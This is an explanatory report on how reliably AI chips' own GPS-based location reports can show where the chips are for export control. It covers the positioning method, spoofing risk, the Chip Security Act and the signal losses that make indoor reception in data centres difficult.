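# Reliability of AI chips' own location reports, indoors and under attack

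## What it means for a chip to report its own location

AI chips are processors that carry out the many parallel calculations needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and operators install them by the thousand in data centres. A chip reports its own location when it, or a receiver attached to it, works out a position from outside signals, such as those of the Global Positioning System (GPS), and sends the result to a verifier. The verifier is the regulator, chip maker or auditor who has to judge the report, often from another country and with only the message to go on. A phone does much the same job when its owner orders a taxi, but the holder of a chip, who has physical control of it, may want the report to be false.

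Governments want to know where these chips are because they have tried to control who may have them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, above all to China, but the restriction takes effect at the border. After the initial export, the responsible agency has no reliable way to know where the chips go, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in an interview for AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Some of them go to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped active routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian transshipment. In early December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that buyers had diverted some of the company's chips to China, which reversed years of denials, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer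 Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. The number is uncertain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 for 2024 alone, but it is a campaign group that has endorsed a bill to make location checks compulsory. Such checks could also benefit honest owners. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that owners could use them to show cheaply that they still have their chips, and that governments might then feel less need to extend controls to more countries.

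### Three families of method

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts the ways of locating a distant device into three families. In an asset-reported mechanism, the device determines its own location from outside signals and reports it to the verifier. GPS is the obvious example, and the typical accuracy is about 3 to 100 metres.

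A topology-based mechanism infers a device's location by looking up its IP address, or the Wi-Fi routers and cell towers it can detect, in a database of known positions. Mobile phone networks locate handsets this way, to within about 50 to 500 metres in most urban areas.

In a delay-based mechanism, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. The verifier converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance, since no signal can travel faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is meant to be in Malaysia. A quick enough answer to a nearby server shows that the chip is not much further away. The method is precise only to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and where the servers are.

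Those ranges describe what the methods achieve when nobody interferes with them. The ranking changes when interference is possible. For export control, IAPS recommends the coarsest family and advises regulators not to rely on either of the others alone. The reason is that a delay-based verifier, or a server it trusts, takes the measurement itself, whereas an asset-reported verifier receives a location that a device in the holder's possession has already calculated. Real systems can mix the families. Many phones, for example, use assisted GPS, which combines satellite signals with information from cell towers.

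### How a receiver finds its position

GPS is the American global navigation satellite system (GNSS), and Galileo is the European one. All such systems work on the same principle, which the European Space Agency's *An intuitive approach to the GNSS positioning* (2011) explains with a ship and some lighthouses. A lighthouse sounds a horn exactly every ten minutes, and a sailor with a perfect clock hears it 20 seconds late. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so the lighthouse is about 6.8 kilometres away, and the ship is somewhere on a circle of that radius around it. A second lighthouse gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points. If one point is on land, the sailor can rule it out; otherwise, the sailor needs a third lighthouse to tell which point is right.

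Each navigation satellite broadcasts a radio signal containing the time of transmission and data from which the receiver can calculate where the satellite was. The receiver subtracts the transmission time from the arrival time and multiplies the result by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite.

Unlike the sailor, an ordinary receiver doesn't have a perfect clock. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a timing error that small puts the distance off by 300 metres. Satellites carry atomic clocks, which are stable over a day to about one part in 10¹³ or better. An ordinary receiver has a quartz clock, which is stable to about one part in 10⁹, according to ESA. If a clock with that error runs uncorrected for a day, it drifts by about 86 millionths of a second, and the measured distance to every satellite is wrong by about 26 kilometres.

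Designers could fit an atomic clock in every receiver. They use a cheaper trick. Because the receiver times all the satellites with the same bad clock, the error is the same in every measurement, and the receiver can treat it as one more unknown. For each satellite *i*, at known coordinates (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the measured distance Rᵢ is

Rᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

where x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. (Engineers call Rᵢ a pseudorange, because the clock error contaminates it. Small errors from the atmosphere and elsewhere come on top.) There are four unknowns, x, y, z and b, so the receiver needs four equations and therefore at least four satellites. As Penn State's *The Navigation Solution* points out, this is what makes a quartz clock good enough. Strictly speaking the four equations have two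 solutions, but for a receiver on the ground one of them lies far out in space.

The receiver therefore calculates the time together with its location. Once it has solved for b, it can correct its own clock to within 100 billionths of a second, according to the US government's *GPS and Telling Time*. Here, a position fix means one computed location with its time and estimated error. Because the time and location come from the same signals, somebody who can falsify those signals can falsify both, so the time is not a separate check on the location.

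GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and receive nothing back from receivers. The operators of GPS therefore have no record of who picked up a signal or where, so they could not confirm or contradict a chip's report.

### Why a precise fix can be wrong

Under open sky, a smartphone's GPS position is typically accurate to within 4.9 metres, according to the US government's *GPS Accuracy*. The government also commits to an average error of no more than 2 metres, 95 per cent of the time, in distances measured from the satellites' signals. On one day in April 2021 the error was about a third of that. This commitment covers only the signal in space, not the receiver, the building around it, anything that happens to the signal on the way down, or what somebody does with the calculated position afterwards.

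Suppose an exporter is allowed to sell a chip only to a data centre in Singapore, and the verifier receives a fix in the middle of that data centre with an estimated error of 3 metres. The chip may have left months ago while the receiver stayed behind, in which case the fix is correct for the receiver but not for the chip. Or the receiver may have travelled with the chip, while a transmitter beside it imitates the signals it would pick up in Singapore. IAPS describes a demonstration at sea in which University of Texas at Austin researchers used false GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting anything. The estimated error doesn't protect against false signals, because the receiver calculates it from satellite geometry and measurement noise, and a well-made imitation can produce as small an estimate as the real signals would.

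Precision is how narrowly a fix locates the chip, and reliability is whether the verifier can believe it. Export control usually needs less precision than a fix provides. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so a fix accurate to 3 metres is no better than one accurate to 500 metres for telling which of the two cities a chip is in. A bound of 100 kilometres that the holder cannot easily fake is more useful than either fix without such protection. Precision matters more when the verifier wants to know which building a chip is in, or when a border is nearby.

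### Five links from signal to judgement

For a report to support the conclusion that a particular chip is at a particular place, five things have to be true together:

1. A usable signal reaches the receiver.
2. The signal is genuine, and it belongs to the place and moment at which the receiver picks it up.
3. The receiver is intact and is next to the chip that the report names.
4. The chip or receiver signs the report, and the report reaches the verifier.
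5. The verifier interprets the report correctly.

Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and a data centre surrounds its chips with metal and radio noise. IAPS thinks chips there are unlikely to receive GPS consistently. A chip may therefore have no location to report even when its holder is honest.

A strong, clear signal is not necessarily genuine, because it may come from a transmitter in the next room. Spoofing means feeding a receiver false signals so that it computes a false position or time, and it is cheap to do against ordinary civilian GPS, which has no encryption. Replay means passing on genuine signals that someone received at another place or time. The second half of the condition is needed because a replayed signal can be authentic in every part and still produce a wrong position.

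The receiver and chip must stay together, which would be automatic if the receiver were part of the chip. But space on an advanced chip is scarce, and IAPS doubts that the extra antennas or motion sensors of a spoofing-resistant receiver would fit. A designer is therefore likely to put the receiver on the circuit board, in the rack or on the roof. The chip's holder can then try to move the two farther apart, and binding is the assurance that nobody has done so.

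Signing relies on attestation, a signed statement by which hardware proves its identity and what software it runs. A sound signature shows the verifier which device sent the report and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show that the position was true when the device signed it, because a chip that receives false signals will sign a false position just as it would a true one. Delivery can fail because the network goes down or because the holder disconnects it.

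The verifier must then judge from the reported coordinates whether the chip is where it should be. This requires a map, a record of where the chip ought to be, and a rule for handling old, borderline or missing reports, and any of these can be wrong. Ordinary satellite navigation has a similar problem. The government notes in *GPS Accuracy* that the hardware is often working properly when faulty mapping software misleads the user. A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false alert is an alarm about a chip that is where it should be, and a missed diversion occurs when the verifier accepts the reports of a chip that has been moved.

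The links also differ in whether the verifier can notice a failure. When reception or delivery fails, the verifier typically gets a poor report or none, and so knows that something is wrong. When the signal is false or the receiver has been separated from the chip, the report looks just like a good one because it arrives on time, is properly signed, and has a small estimated error.

### Random faults and deliberate ones

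Suppose that each link works 99 per cent of the time and that they fail independently. The chance that all five work at once is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. Roughly one report in twenty therefore fails somewhere, although no single part of the system seems bad. Over a large fleet this is a lot of failures. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use to verify where their chips are, covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. If a fleet of 100,000 chips reported through a chain like this one, each round would produce about 4,900 failures with no wrongdoing behind any of them. (The 99 per cent is an illustration and not a measurement of that tool or any other.)

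If a random fault makes one report fail, the next will probably succeed. The chance that three in a row fail is only about one in 8,500 if the failures are independent, but that figure doesn't hold when failures share a cause. If a whole hall of chips shares one rooftop antenna, for example, a broken cable stops all their reports until somebody repairs it. Even so, an engineer can measure such faults, plan for them and buy spare parts.

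This arithmetic doesn't apply to a holder who is trying to deceive, because the holder will attack whichever link is easiest to break, however strong the others are. If four of the chain's five links are improved from 99 to 99.99 per cent, the whole chain works about 99 per cent of the time against random faults, but it is no more secure against an attacker who targets the fifth. Repetition no longer helps either, because a false signal that deceives a receiver on Monday will very likely deceive it on Tuesday, and a long record of consistent reports may only make the verifier more confident in a false position. A figure such as 99 per cent also means little for a link under attack if it comes from tests that involved no attacks.

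When the holder is trying to deceive the verifier, the useful measure is how much money, skill and risk of discovery it takes to get a false report accepted. For the whole chain, that is roughly what the easiest successful attack on any one link requires. Breaking a link isn't always enough, because the verifier must also accept the result. A holder who jams the signal or cuts the network produces silence, which hides a moved chip only if the verifier tolerates it. If the verifier excuses every gap as poor reception, the easiest attack is to unplug a cable.

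## Deciding what the report must prove, and against whom

The same location report can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Before examining any receiver or signal, a verifier has to decide what claim about the chip the report should support, who might want to falsify the report, and what will happen if it is wrong.

### Four claims a report might support

The least demanding claim is that a chip is not in a forbidden country. IAPS calls this the anti-smuggling problem and separates it from the general problem of locating any chip anywhere. It thinks a solution to the first is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while the general problem still has several unresolved issues.

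The precision this claim needs depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden territory. If *d* is the distance from the reported position to that territory, and *r* is the radius within which the chip's true position should lie, the report supports the claim only when *r* is smaller than *d*. For a chip in Gdansk, Poland, an error of 1,000 kilometres is acceptable if the forbidden country is China, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away. If the forbidden country is Russia, the same error makes the report worthless, because the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is only about 100 kilometres from Gdansk. The border is nearer still, so a verifier would want an error of 50 kilometres or less. IAPS gives a distance of about 600 kilometres between Seoul and the Chinese city of Qingdao, but if North Korea is also forbidden, the report must be much more precise, because North Korea begins within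 60 kilometres of Seoul.

A verifier may instead want to know that the chip is in a named country. The whole circle of possible positions then has to fall inside that country, so even borders with friendly countries matter. Słubice, for example, is a Polish town across a river from Germany. If a chip there reports its location with an error of 5 kilometres, the report can't show that the chip is in Poland, even though nobody would mind if it were in Germany. Proving the country makes sense when a licence names one and the verifier has to hold the licensee to it. Otherwise, it requires extra precision for little benefit.

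To show that a chip is at a named site, the report has to be accurate to perhaps 100 or 200 metres, and the verifier needs a record to compare it with. IAPS suggests a central registry of each chip's serial number, purchaser and place of deployment. In Gdansk, such a report could distinguish the licensed data centre from a warehouse across town. Delay-based methods are far too coarse for this, which is the main reason a verifier would accept the weaknesses of GPS.

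The last claim, that a chip has not moved since installation, is about change, so a receiver that always places itself 300 metres too far north would still reveal a move of 5 kilometres. But the claim is only as reliable as the first report. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers usually re-export chips from a shell company or distributor in a third country that imported them legally. If a chip went straight to Kaliningrad and made its first report from there, under a false signal for Gdansk, its later record would show no movement. Somebody therefore has to see the chip at the site when the record begins.

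The choice of claim also affects what a dishonest holder must fake. As IAPS points out, a company hiding a chip in China may not care where the false position is, so long as it is outside China. If the report must show that the chip is at a named site, the holder has to fake that exact location. This requirement gives less protection than it seems to, because someone who can spoof GPS can usually choose the coordinates.

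### Three kinds of adversary

IAPS sorts the people who might falsify a location report into three classes, taken from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. The classes differ in how much an attacker will spend and how much they fear discovery.

A minimally adversarial holder spends little and is very averse to being caught. The example is an American technology company under domestic regulation. Basic security is enough here, and IAPS thinks that accurate but insecure methods such as GPS will probably do, since the company has little to gain from cheating and a lot to lose. (The signal would still have to reach the chip.)

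A covertly adversarial holder will spend a lot of money but wants to avoid discovery. IAPS puts international shell companies in this class, along with firms with suspicious ties to adversarial governments. It calls for "exceptionally secure software and/or hardware" against them, and gives export control enforcement against large international companies as the typical use.

An openly adversarial holder, such as a rogue state or its intelligence service, will spend very large sums and does not mind being caught. Only provably secure protection is enough against such a holder, meaning that its designers can demonstrate that it holds, not just that nobody has broken it yet. The harder cases of export control and the verification of treaties fall into this category.

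The price of an attack does little to separate these classes. IAPS cites one demonstration in which researchers spoofed GPS for about $200, and another in which an attack on a topology-based method cost less than $120. Any company that can afford an AI chip can afford either attack. The prospect of punishment keeps the American company honest, so a report that relies on it can be trusted only while the chip's holder expects to be around to be punished.

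For that reason, shell companies don't fit neatly into the covert class. Grunewald says they disappear once the chips have gone on to China. Such a company needs to avoid discovery for a few weeks, and after that it doesn't care whether it is discovered. The eventual user in China may be beyond the reach of American penalties from the start. A verifier who classifies the holder by the name on the licence will therefore tend to choose protections that are too weak. It is safer to ask who would have the chip after a successful diversion and what that party would spend to keep it hidden.

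### What an error costs

Suppose a verifier watches 10,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 100 of them, and the system flags 90 per cent of the diverted chips and 1 per cent of the honest ones. It will raise 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so slightly more than half of its alerts will be wrong. Whether this is a good system depends on what the verifier does with an alert.

If an alert is only a lead for investigators, the system is excellent. An inspector who follows the alerts finds a diverted chip in about every two checked, compared with one in every hundred when picking at random. A false alert leads to an unnecessary telephone call or visit. A missed diversion leaves investigators no worse off than without the system, provided they haven't cancelled other checks because of it. IAPS expects that regulators could use location reports this way to focus their efforts and trace stolen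 chips.

Errors do more harm when the report is a condition of a licence. A false alert may delay an honest company's next shipment or lead to the loss of its licence. A missed diversion also does more damage, because the accepted report is then evidence in the licence holder's favour. The 99 false alerts would be tolerable only if the holder had time to answer them and the authority checked by some other means before acting.

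Automatic restriction is the most dangerous use of a location report. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working, or loses some of its capability, when nobody can verify its location. In the example, the system would shut down 99 honest chips, and a broken antenna cable could shut down a whole hall. Anyone who could jam the signal near a data centre could also stop the work inside. A holder who can spoof the signal could keep a diverted chip running, so the restriction would fall mostly on people with bad reception.

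### What the Chip Security Act asks for

Congress has been working since May 2025 on the Chip Security Act, which would settle some of these questions for American chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate as S. 1705, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House as H.R. 3447. The House bill had four Republican and four Democratic sponsors (US House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original text required exporters to equip covered chips with location verification within 180 days. Licence holders would also have to report any chip found in the wrong place, diverted or tampered with. The text did not specify a verification method, only that the techniques should be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

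The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025), a proposed replacement text, loosened the bill by moving the deadline to one year and adding a list of acceptable mechanisms that began with on-site audits and inventories. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

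Industry was less united. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that same month, calling it new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm it. Nvidia's later decision to require some overseas customers to use Fleet Intelligence also suggests that it could comply.

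The Act is moving through Congress as part of the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Huizenga drafted it as an amendment to the House version in June 2026, and the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate version included the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Lawmakers were still circulating revised wording that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the final package. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that the text had changed minimally, but negotiators had not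 yet released it and neither chamber had voted on it. The Act was therefore likely to become law but was not law yet.

### Does the bill require location technology?

Published accounts disagree on whether the Chip Security Act requires location tracking or allows alternatives. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill implements location verification. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* also says it requires location tracking. But Eastland writes of location tracking "or inventory monitoring", and Infobae mentions inspections and sworn declarations as alternatives.

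The text supports the second pair. Under the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version of 28 June, the Commerce Department must require a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. It can accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company that keeps them under continuous and secure control, or from another body that the department considers reliable;
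- "ping-based" verification through a trusted server at a known place, which is a delay-based mechanism;
- other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

A company could therefore satisfy the law by counting its chips, if the department agreed. The department could also require something stronger for some buyers, because the amendment allows requirements to vary by region and by party.

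GPS is not on the list. An asset-reported mechanism would have to qualify under the last heading, so its supporters would need to persuade the department that it gives significant confidence. The Act also would not direct the department to mandate location verification that requires physical changes to a product's hardware. A receiver built into a chip or server looks like such a change, but one on the data centre's roof may not be. Companies could still add receivers voluntarily.

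The required claim is the least demanding of those above, that the chip has not gone to a forbidden country. These destinations of concern are countries under an American arms embargo and any others the department names. But the department may also record the location and current user of every covered chip, which is closer to a site claim. The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches or geofencing, which ties a chip's operation to an area. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

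### What Congress leaves to the Commerce Department

The amendment sets no accuracy figure in metres or kilometres. That is defensible, since Gdansk and Seoul need different figures, but it leaves the choice to the department. The only wording on reliability is "reliable" and "significant confidence", with no maximum rate of false alerts or missed diversions and no minimum share of reports that must arrive. The phrase "feasible and appropriate", kept from 2025, ties the first requirements to techniques that exist when the Act becomes law, so a better receiver invented later could be added only through a later round of rules.

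The treatment of tampering has changed most. Under the 2025 draft, the department "shall" make licence holders report credible information about tampering or a wrong location. Under the 2026 amendment, the final rule "may" include a duty to report. That duty would be broader, because it would apply when a mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip has not been diverted. A chip that sends no report could meet that test even when nobody has evidence against its holder. The rule would have to allow reasonable time for checks and repairs, and the department would decide how long.

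The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. Within two years it would also have to study how easily an adversary could defeat the available methods and what doing so at scale would cost. That cost estimate matters most against a dishonest holder, and the rules ought to depend on it, but it would be due a year after them. The department could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and it met certain other conditions.

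### Requirements for 10,000 chips in Malaysia

Grunewald names Malaysia as a typical staging point for smuggling, and says that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. If an American company wanted to export 10,000 chips to a cloud provider in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, a verifier might write the following requirements. The figures are illustrative and don't come from the bill.

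1. The reports must show that no chip is in a destination of concern, with an error of at most 500 kilometres.
2. They must also show that each chip is at the licensed site, with an error of at most 200 metres.
3. An inspector records the serial numbers at the site on installation. Any chip that has not appeared there within 30 days of export counts as missing.
4. Every chip reports daily, and the verifier must learn within seven days if 100 or more have left.
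5. The protections must hold against a covert adversary with the resources of whoever would receive the diverted chips. No single false signal may change the reported position of more than 100 chips.
6. The whole shipment may cause at most 50 false alerts a year.
7. The exporter tells the Commerce Department of any sign of tampering within two days.
8. An alert leads to a question and then to an inspection. Only the inspection can cost the holder its licence, and no chip shuts down automatically.

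The first two requirements are separate because they need different evidence. Johor is roughly 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan and about 1,100 from the southern tip of Myanmar, which is also under an American arms embargo. A location estimate that is off by 500 kilometres would still exclude both countries, and a delay-based method might achieve that accuracy without any satellite signal. GPS is included for the second requirement. If it fails, the verifier can no longer confirm that the chips are in the building but may still know that they are not in China. The list omits the intermediate claim that the chips are in Malaysia. Singapore is little more than a kilometre away at the narrowest point, so that claim would need almost as much precision as the site claim and would add nothing to it.

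Ten thousand chips that report daily produce 3.65 million reports a year, so a limit of 50 false alerts allows only one per 73,000 reports. At the failure rate of the five-link chain described earlier, about 490 reports would fail every day. The verifier therefore cannot treat every failed report as an alert, and has to group failures that share a cause and wait to see which persist. The threshold of 100 chips helps, but a holder could remove 99 chips, worth almost $3 million at an assumed $30,000 each, without crossing it. A verifier who cares about losses of that size needs a lower threshold and more inspectors, or a regular count on site.

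The fifth requirement concerns how little it costs to spoof many chips that share an antenna. If all 10,000 chips took their position from one receiver on the roof, the holder could fool them with a $200 spoofer, or two cents a chip. With one receiver for every 100 chips, the holder would have to fool 100 receivers, but at $200 each the spoofers would still cost only $20,000, for a shipment worth $300 million. Separate receivers add work and give the holder more chances to make a mistake, but they don't compensate for receivers that are easy to fool.

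Seven days is also longer than a cargo flight to China, so even if the reports met every requirement on the list, diverted chips might be running there before anyone in Washington read the alert. The reports would limit how long a diversion went unnoticed, but the Act would not give the department a way to switch the chips off.

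## Getting a position fix inside a data centre

An operator in Johor who has to show every day that each chip is within 200 metres of the licensed site might use GPS, which is far more accurate than that outdoors. But it is hard to get enough signal to a chip in a metal rack indoors.

### How faint the signal is

The official interface specification for GPS signals, *IS-GPS-200N* (2022), sets the minimum power of the main civilian signal near the ground at about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Engineers write such quantities in decibels. A decibel (dB) figure is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two powers, so 10 dB is a factor of ten, 20 dB a hundred and 30 dB a thousand. A figure in dBm compares a power with one milliwatt, and the GPS minimum is −128.5 dBm. Losses in decibels can be subtracted directly, so a building that weakens the signal by 30 dB lets through one thousandth of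 the power and leaves −158.5 dBm.

Even under open sky, the natural noise in a receiver is more than fifty times as strong as this signal. The receiver can still find the signal because each satellite repeats a known pattern of 1,023 pulses every millisecond. The receiver slides its own copy of the pattern along the noisy input until the two match. Adding up 20 repetitions increases the pattern's power twenty times as much as the noise power, a gain of 13 dB.

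Combining repetitions of the pattern gets harder after 20 milliseconds. The satellite also sends data at 50 bits per second, and each new bit can invert the pattern, so repetitions from before and after the change cancel out. A high-sensitivity receiver avoids this by fetching the data over a network, or by combining the repetitions in a way that ignores their sign, which strengthens the signal less. It can't simply amplify the indoor signal, because that amplifies the noise as well.

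### Subtracting the building

How much of the signal a building removes depends on its materials. ITU's *Prediction of building entry loss* (2023), a statistical model from the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides buildings into "thermally efficient" ones, which have materials such as metal-coated glass, foil-backed panels or thick reinforced concrete, and "traditional" ones, which do not. At the GPS frequency, the model gives a median loss of about 15 dB in traditional buildings and 31 dB in thermally efficient ones for a signal that arrives horizontally. Most satellites are higher in the sky, and for one 45 degrees above the horizon the medians rise to about 23 and 38 dB.

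The ordinary receiver described in Garmin's *GPS 15 Technical Specifications* needs a signal of at least −135 dBm. The receiver chip in Sony's *CXD2956AGL-1* data sheet can find satellites at −139 dBm in normal mode and −150 dBm in high-sensitivity mode, and can keep following a satellite it has already found down to −152 dBm. Sony obtained these figures with a high-gain antenna and an extra amplifier, so a receiver squeezed into a server may do worse.

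| Building and satellite position | Median loss | Signal left | Garmin receiver | Sony receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 dB | −128.5 dBm | Works | Works |
| Traditional, satellite near the horizon | 15 dB | −143.5 dBm | Fails | Finds it in high-sensitivity mode |
| Traditional, satellite at 45° | 23 dB | −151.5 dBm | Fails | Can follow it but not find it |
| Thermally efficient, satellite near the horizon | 31 dB | −159.5 dBm | Fails | Fails |
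| Thermally efficient, satellite at 45° | 38 dB | −166.5 dBm | Fails | Fails |

These comparisons use the guaranteed minimum, and real signals are often a few decibels stronger. Newer receivers can also track weaker signals, with advertised limits around −165 dBm. But a receiver has to find the satellites before it can track them, and makers still specify about −148 dBm for a start without outside help. A phone carried in from the street may therefore keep its fix for a while in a building where a server that has never been near a window cannot get one. The receiver also needs signals from at least four satellites, so one signal through a doorway isn't enough.

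Losses vary very widely around these medians. In thermally efficient buildings, with the satellite at 45 degrees, the same model gives a loss of about 21 dB or less in the most favourable tenth of cases and 56 dB or more in the least favourable tenth. The Sony receiver could only just find a satellite with a 21 dB loss, and at 56 dB the signal would be more than a thousand times too weak.

GPS reception in a data centre is probably worse than these figures suggest. Neither of the ITU's two classes is specifically for data centres, and the model assumes that a receiver is equally likely to be anywhere in the building, including beside a window. The model also leaves out the server's case. GPS signals have a wavelength of 19 centimetres, and very little of such a wave gets through a metal sheet with ventilation holes a few millimetres wide. The servers also add radio noise. IAPS therefore has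 good reason to doubt GPS reception in these buildings, at least for a receiver inside a server.

Anyone who needs the signal loss for a particular hall has to measure it. The ITU's method is to record the signal at many points outside the building and many inside at the same height, then take the difference between the two medians. A companion compilation by ITU (2023) covers similar measurements made with satellites, a helicopter beside an office building and balloons near houses. It would be more useful for a chip verifier to put the intended receivers in the racks for a few weeks, with the servers running and the doors shut, and count how many of the required fixes arrive.

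### Reflected signals

Some of the signal that gets in has bounced off walls, floors or neighbouring buildings on the way. This is called multipath, and it affects both the signal's strength and the distance the receiver calculates from it.

Waves that arrive by different routes reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. At the GPS frequency, a strong spot and a weak one can be as little as 5 centimetres apart, about the height of one thin server, so one server may get a usable signal while its neighbour gets none. The pattern can change when somebody opens a rack door. The ITU guidance even allows for a stronger signal just inside an outer wall than outside it.

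A receiver calculates distance from travel time, so a 60-metre detour makes the satellite seem 60 metres too far away. Outdoors, the direct signal usually arrives too, ahead of its reflections, and a good receiver can favour it. Indoors, the roof may block the direct signal while a reflection gets through. The resulting error in the fix depends on which satellites' signals took detours and where those satellites are in the sky. The fix can easily be tens of metres out while the receiver's own error estimate stays small, because a reflected signal can be steady and fairly strong. An error of that size hardly matters for a 200-metre test of whether a chip is at the licensed site, but it would matter to a verifier who wanted to know which of two neighbouring halls the chip was in.

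Something odd happens if the detours are all the same. Suppose that every satellite's signal enters the building through one skylight, at a point *a*, and travels a further ℓ metres from there to the receiver. If *s*ᵢ is the position of satellite *i*, the distance the receiver measures is

Rᵢ = |sᵢ − a| + ℓ + c·b

where c·b is the same clock-error term as before. The last two terms are the same for every satellite, so the receiver has no way to separate them. It treats the extra distance ℓ as clock error and calculates the position of the skylight. Real skylights are rarely so neat, but a roof antenna on a cable creates exactly this situation, and so does an indoor repeater.

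### A roof antenna and a cable

The obvious remedy is to put the antenna on the roof, where it can receive the signal. Many data centres already have GPS antennas there, because they use GPS time to keep their computers' clocks synchronised. A cable carries the signal down to a receiver in a rack, and splitters can share it among many receivers.

The engineering is routine. A hundred metres of good coaxial cable may weaken the signal by 15 to 20 dB, and splitting it equally among 100 receivers weakens it by another 20 dB. An amplifier next to the antenna makes up for both losses by strengthening the signal before it enters the cable. The fix is as accurate as any other under open sky, typically within a few metres. If a complete installation cost, say, $50,000, it would add $5 per chip for the 10,000 chips in Johor, which the earlier example valued at $30,000 each.

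However, the receiver calculates the antenna's position, not the chips'. By the formula above, 100 metres of cable puts the receiver's clock out by about 0.4 millionths of a second but doesn't change the calculated position. A much longer cable would only increase the clock error. All 10,000 chips would report the same point on the roof, whichever hall they were in. How reliably that report shows that the chips are at the other end of the cable depends on how well the receiver and its connections are protected.

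O'Gara and colleagues expect that the chips' owners or users would have to set up any satellite antennas. That makes sense for roof maintenance, but it is awkward for a verifier because the chips' holder would have installed the equipment that supplies the evidence. An inspector who visits to record serial numbers could check the antenna and cable at the same time.

### Repeaters inside the hall

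A repeater also starts with a roof antenna, but instead of running a cable to every receiver it broadcasts the amplified signal inside the hall. Receivers in the servers can pick it up as if the roof were not there. This saves a lot of cabling, and the indoor transmitter needs almost no power. To give a receiver 20 metres away the same −128.5 dBm that it would get outdoors, it has to send out only about a quarter of a billionth of a watt for each satellite. (This assumes simple antennas and nothing in between. If a closed rack takes away 30 dB, the transmitter needs a thousand times as much, which is still very little.)

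With a repeater, as with a shared cable, every receiver in the room calculates the position of the roof antenna. The path through the air from the repeater to a given rack adds the same delay to every satellite's signal, so that delay also becomes part of the calculated clock error. Two servers at opposite ends of a 100-metre hall report the same coordinates, and moving one across the room doesn't change its reported position.

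If a repeater's roof antenna picks up the indoor transmitter, the system amplifies its own output, as happens when a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker. A receiver near a window may get both the original and the repeated signals and calculate an inaccurate position. Signals that leak out can disturb navigation near the building, which is why radio regulators restrict repeaters. An operator would have to check whether the local authority permits one.

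Repeaters also create a problem for verifiers. A repeater makes receivers accept signals picked up somewhere else, and a holder who wants to relay signals dishonestly needs much the same equipment. If a rule approved repeaters, finding one in a data hall would not seem unusual.

### Stronger signals from low orbit

Satellite Time and Location (STL) is a commercial positioning signal from the Iridium communications satellites, which orbit at about 780 kilometres. GPS satellites orbit at about 20,200 kilometres. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so if both kinds of satellite transmitted equally strongly towards a point directly below, the STL signal would arrive (20,200 ÷ 780)², or roughly 670, times as strong (28 dB).

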